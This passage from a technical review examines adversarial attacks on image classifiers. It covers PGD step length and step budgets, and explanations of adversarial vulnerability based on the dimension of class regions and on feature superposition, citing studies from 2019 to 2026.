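A badly chosen step length can weaken an attack as well as change its step count. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested classifiers of network traffic and found that ten PGD steps of 0.01 were a weaker attack than one FGSM step. This is partly because ten such steps move a coordinate by at most 0.1, while FGSM with a limit of 0.3 moves it by 0.3 at once. Distance cannot be the only reason, because steps of 0.005 worked better than steps of 0.01. The paper recommends setting the step length in proportion to the limit.

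PGD also does not reliably measure the distance to the boundary, because it maximises the loss within a limit and does not look for the nearest crossing. In a 2019 example from Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, maximising the loss within an L2 limit of 0.5 produced an adversarial image 0.494 away from the original, although the boundary was only 0.178 away.

With a random start, the attack begins from a point other than the image itself. This can help PGD escape a bad path, but Doldo and colleagues gained little from it. New starts lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points on seven CIFAR networks. A more elaborate attack can also be weaker. Untuned Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step length, left four of these networks with 7 to 12 points more accuracy than fixed-step PGD did.

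The usual recommendation for a reliable evaluation is at least 1,000 steps per image. Doldo and colleagues showed that many of these steps are redundant. Each step of PGD with a fixed step length depends only on the current point, so if the attack returns to an earlier point, it will repeat the same path forever without changing the label. An evaluation can therefore stop attacking an image once a point repeats. On eight of the twelve defended networks, the median unfooled image reached such a repeat within 33 to 88 steps. On two others it took 442 and 578 steps, and on the last two most images had not repeated after 1,000.

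Even 1,000 steps of one attack can miss errors that other attacks find. The accuracies after 1,000 steps were within 1 percentage point of those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a set of different attacks, for all but one of the ImageNet networks, but the gaps were up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, going from 10 to 50 steps lowered the accuracy of the LIET network by 0.7 points, and switching to AutoAttack lowered it by another 6 points.

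## Class regions with too many dimensions and layers with too many features

The number of steps needed to cross a decision boundary describes the surroundings of one image at a time. Two recent explanations of adversarial examples are based on dimension instead. One uses the estimated dimension of the whole region that a network assigns to a class, and the other uses the number of properties a layer represents relative to the number of dimensions it has. Distances are L2 unless another norm is given.

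### Everything a network calls a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all images to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. Unlike the data manifold, this set depends on the network. For "cat", it includes any noise image that the network confidently labels "cat", as well as photographs of cats.

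To sample this set, each run starts from an image of random pixel values and follows the gradient that makes "cat" more probable, keeping the pixels in the valid range, until the probability passes 0.9. Up to a million runs per class give a cloud of points, and two methods estimate its dimension.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the cloud along its principal directions:

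(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The first method divides the square of the summed variances by the sum of their squares. Three equal variances give a dimension of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because directions with less variance count for less. The second method compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a line, the second distance is typically twice the first, but in 20 dimensions it is only about 3.5% longer. In high dimensions, an accurate estimate would need an impossibly large number of points. With fewer points the method underestimates the dimension, so its figures for networks are lower bounds.

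| Set of images | Input dimension | Participation ratio | Neighbour method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class region, ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Class region, most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | – |
| Class region, ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – |

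Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign exponentially more images to a class than people would. They call this gap exponential misalignment.

They found the same gap in CLIP, which matches images with captions. The regions for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters each had more than 135,000 dimensions. CLIP gives no probabilities here, so they required a similarity score of 0.6 between image and caption. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against such simple captions, so these regions exclude most real photographs of the things named.

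### Why a high-dimensional set should be near everything

Take two random points in the cube of possible images. In each coordinate, their squared difference averages 1/6, so over d coordinates the squared distance averages d/6, or 512 for CIFAR-10. Now replace one of the points with a flat set of dimension q that extends without limit. A point can slide along the set for free in q directions, and only the other d − q directions contribute to the distance:

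average squared distance = (d − q)/6

With q = 20 this is 509, a distance of 22.6. With q = 3,060 it is 2, a distance of 1.4.

Real class regions have limited extent, so Salvatore and colleagues model them as ellipsoids. If R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, the average squared distance is approximately

(d − q)/6 + [ max(0, √(q/6) − R) ]²

The second term is the extra distance to an ellipsoid that does not reach far enough. A simulation used radii between 6 and 30, chosen so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid roughly matched the estimated volume of an ordinary network's class region. The average squared distance fell from about 500 at low dimension to about 50 at full dimension.

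A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but a standard CIFAR-10 attack makes an L∞ change of 8 grey levels, which has an L2 size of at most 1.74. Even with every dimension filled, the model region is therefore about four times too far away to explain the attack. The model predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but real class regions must come closer to images than smooth ellipsoids of the same volume do.

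### The tests on 18 networks

If the hypothesis is right, networks with lower-dimensional class regions should be harder to fool, and those regions should lie farther from any given point. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, with robust accuracy measured at an L∞ limit of 8 grey levels. They report a clear negative correlation between dimension and robust accuracy but give no coefficient. None of the networks' designers had tried to reduce the dimension.

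Samples from the regions with the fewest dimensions were also the most recognisable. One network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class, and all its samples looked like noise. Another, with 71% robust accuracy, had ratios of 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some of the samples from these classes looked like the animals.

The distances matched the second prediction. The average squared distance from a noise image to the point where the search stopped was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Starting from photographs, as attackers do, gave slightly shorter distances with the same pattern. ImageNet networks also showed both trends.

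These distances are upper bounds, since the search stops at the first confident image it finds rather than the nearest one. The fixed threshold of 0.9 also affects the comparison. Ordinary networks often give their correct labels a probability of 95% or more, but robust networks typically give theirs only 60% to 70%. For a robust network, the threshold therefore excludes most real photographs of the class and leaves a smaller, more distant region. An adversarial example only needs a wrong class to have the highest score, even if its probability is below 0.9.

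### Dimension is not size

In CIFAR-10's input space, balls of radius 0.1 and 10 both have a participation ratio of 3,072. The ellipsoid formula gives an average squared distance of about 508 between the smaller ball and a random point, only slightly less than the average for a single point. Dimension alone therefore does not determine a set's volume or its distance from an image. A web of very thin tubes could also pass close to every image and still have almost no volume, so being close to images does not prove that a class region contains exponentially many images.

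The comparison with people has a similar problem, because it treats photographs as the only images that people recognise. People still recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise in every pixel. The noise can vary independently in all 3,072 coordinates, so the human class region also has 3,072 dimensions, although it is very thin in most of them.

The sampling method is a bigger problem for the main reported figures. If the search barely has to change the starting noise, the samples keep the noise's dimension. A million images of random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 130,800 at ImageNet's, both below the input dimension because the sample is finite. These are almost exactly the values reported for ordinary networks. Single-colour images vary in only three directions, so short searches starting from them would give a ratio of about 3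 for the same class region.

The figure of 3,060 is therefore good evidence that confident "cat" images lie very close to almost any noise image, but it does not measure the region's overall shape. The link between dimension and distance is also partly automatic, because short searches preserve the noise's dimension and long ones can reduce it.

The best reply to the objection about size is that the distances were measured directly, without estimating volume. An older method, from *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), also avoids part of the problem. It searches for the class within random flat subspaces of the input space and finds how many dimensions a subspace needs before the search usually succeeds. If a subspace needs n dimensions, the estimated dimension of the class region is d − n, where d is the dimension of the input space.

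This estimate depends on the region's size as well as its dimension. Suppose the region is a ball of radius r centred at distance D from the starting point. A random n-dimensional subspace through that point typically passes within D√(1 − n/d) of the centre, so it hits the ball once n reaches d(1 − r²/D²). The estimated dimension is then d·r²/D². In CIFAR-10's input space, a ball with r = D/4 would have an estimated dimension of 192, although its actual dimension is 3,072. Two ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10 gave similar results with this method.

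The perceptual-manifold model, like concentration of measure, gives a distance but not a number of gradient steps. In the 2026 experiments, the search never reached the threshold for two combinations of network and class. Salvatore and colleagues also left out networks with masked gradients, because sampling them would have taken far more computation.

### Three features in two dimensions

The second explanation concerns the layers inside a network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "feature" for a property of the input, such as floppy ears, that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with two units can have only two perpendicular directions. If it represents three features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap does little harm when features are sparse, meaning each is absent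 from most inputs, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

For three equally common and important features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer adds up these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A later layer reads feature 1 by taking the dot product with (1, 0), which gives

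x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the true strengths. For an input with strengths (0.6, 0, 0), the three readings are 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the network recovers the input exactly.

Suppose the network classifies feature 1 as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. Raising features 2 and 3 by 0.11 each lowers the reading to 0.49, so the network classifies feature 1 as absent even though its true strength has not changed. The shortest change that lowers the reading to 0.5 is (−0.067, 0.033, 0.033). Its length is 0.082, compared with 0.1 if the features did not overlap.

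The ratio between the two lengths is √1.5, the square root of the number of features per dimension. The same rule holds whenever the directions are spread evenly. The effect is modest in L2, since even 100 features per dimension would bring the threshold only ten times closer. It can be much larger in L∞. If 1,000 features share 100 dimensions in random directions, two of them overlap by about 0.08 on average. Changing every feature by 0.001 in the most harmful direction then shifts one reading by about 0.08, roughly 80 times as much as without overlap.

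This is the same calculation as in the linear explanation, but applied to features instead of pixels. Superposition also gives a reason for the many small weights, because the network needs them to store more features than it has dimensions.

### Changing superposition in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Making the features sparser caused more superposition. Vulnerability to L2 attacks of 10% of the average input length more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They calculated the attacks from the weights because gradient attacks worked poorly when the ReLU units were so often off. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but only training with attacks of 80% of the input's length removed it completely. They hesitated to say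 how much of the vulnerability of practical networks this explains.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the test with 100 features in 20 dimensions, using a single gradient step after adding a little random noise. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip when the features formed pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, but it made networks more robust than expected from that number alone, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

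Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer to represent. In one experiment, 30 of 100 features were strong, with values up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at all four levels of sparsity. But the set-up made this outcome almost inevitable, because the attack's size was 10% of the average input length, or about 1, which is several times larger than any weak feature's value.

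### Classifiers with a narrow layer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, moved from reconstruction to classification. In their toy task the input holds several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The network first compresses the input with a matrix W, then scores each class c by a dot product with a direction w_c. The L2 change that most favours class B over class A is proportional to

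Wᵀ(w_B − w_A)

If the class directions overlap, this change also alters the evidence for unrelated classes. Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction given by the formula. This agreement is expected because the network is linear and the formula is its gradient.

In their other, more informative toy experiments, 1,000 attempts with as many dimensions as classes produced no adversarial example, because every change that altered the predicted label also altered the correct one. Adding classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed steadily reduced robust accuracy. These results show that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples.

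The toy networks also suggest why perturbations transfer. Separately trained networks arranged independent features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When correlations in the data made every network arrange the features in nearly the same way, 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the final scores of vision transformers, a common type of image network. They used the overlaps to predict how each successful attack would affect the classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. Strong weight decay also raised the correlation without a narrow layer, from 0.14 to 0.79, as it reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6.

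These are causal tests on trained image networks, but they change the pattern of an attack's side effects, and the correlation does not measure how long a perturbation has to be. The correlation must also fall when class directions are nearly perpendicular, because the predicted side effects then almost vanish. More importantly, attacks of only 2 grey levels still succeeded on transformers with as many dimensions as classes, unlike in the toy task. Adversarial examples therefore do not require overlap between the class directions, as Stevinson and colleagues stress, although features may still overlap in earlier layers.

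### Counting features in trained networks

Nobody knows the true list of features in an ordinary image network, so researchers estimate it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of normally trained ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that the adversarially trained networks have less superposition, and they know of no other explanation. However, the measure is indirect, and the experiment manipulated robustness rather than superposition.

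Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a less uniform result by counting "effective features". They compute each dictionary direction's share pᵢ of the total activation and take

F = exp( −p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − … )

Four directions with equal shares give F = 4, but if one has 97% and the others 1% each, F is about 1.2. The ratio of F to the number of units measures superposition.

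If superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower F. F fell by up to 60% in narrow networks and on harder tasks, but it rose up to twofold on two-class tasks, and in wide networks it rose even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest ones. A network can therefore become more robust while its layers represent more features.

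The disagreement with Gorton and Lewis may come from the different measures, since a layer can be easy to reconstruct and still use many directions. Bereska and colleagues also warn that their counts depend on how the autoencoder is trained and are useful only for comparisons. But their result does show that fewer features per dimension does not always go with more robustness. An effective feature count does not record which directions overlap, and that overlap mattered in the toy networks.

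### One step or many

In the purely linear toy classifier, one gradient step of the right length is enough to cross the decision boundary. Superposition does not predict how many steps are needed in deeper networks. Gorton and Lewis argue that an attacker can exploit the overlaps between features again at each layer, so that small errors accumulate, but they do not calculate how fast.

They compared one-step and many-step attacks by counting the autoencoder directions active in the ResNet-18. In the last group of layers, unaltered images activated 126 directions on average. FGSM raised this only to 128, while PGD raised it to 351. In the first layer, FGSM activated more directions than PGD, 46 compared with 40. Many small steps may find combinations of features in the deep layers that one long step misses. The extra activity could also be a result of PGD's greater success rather than its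 cause, because an image pushed far into a wrong class may also activate that class's features.
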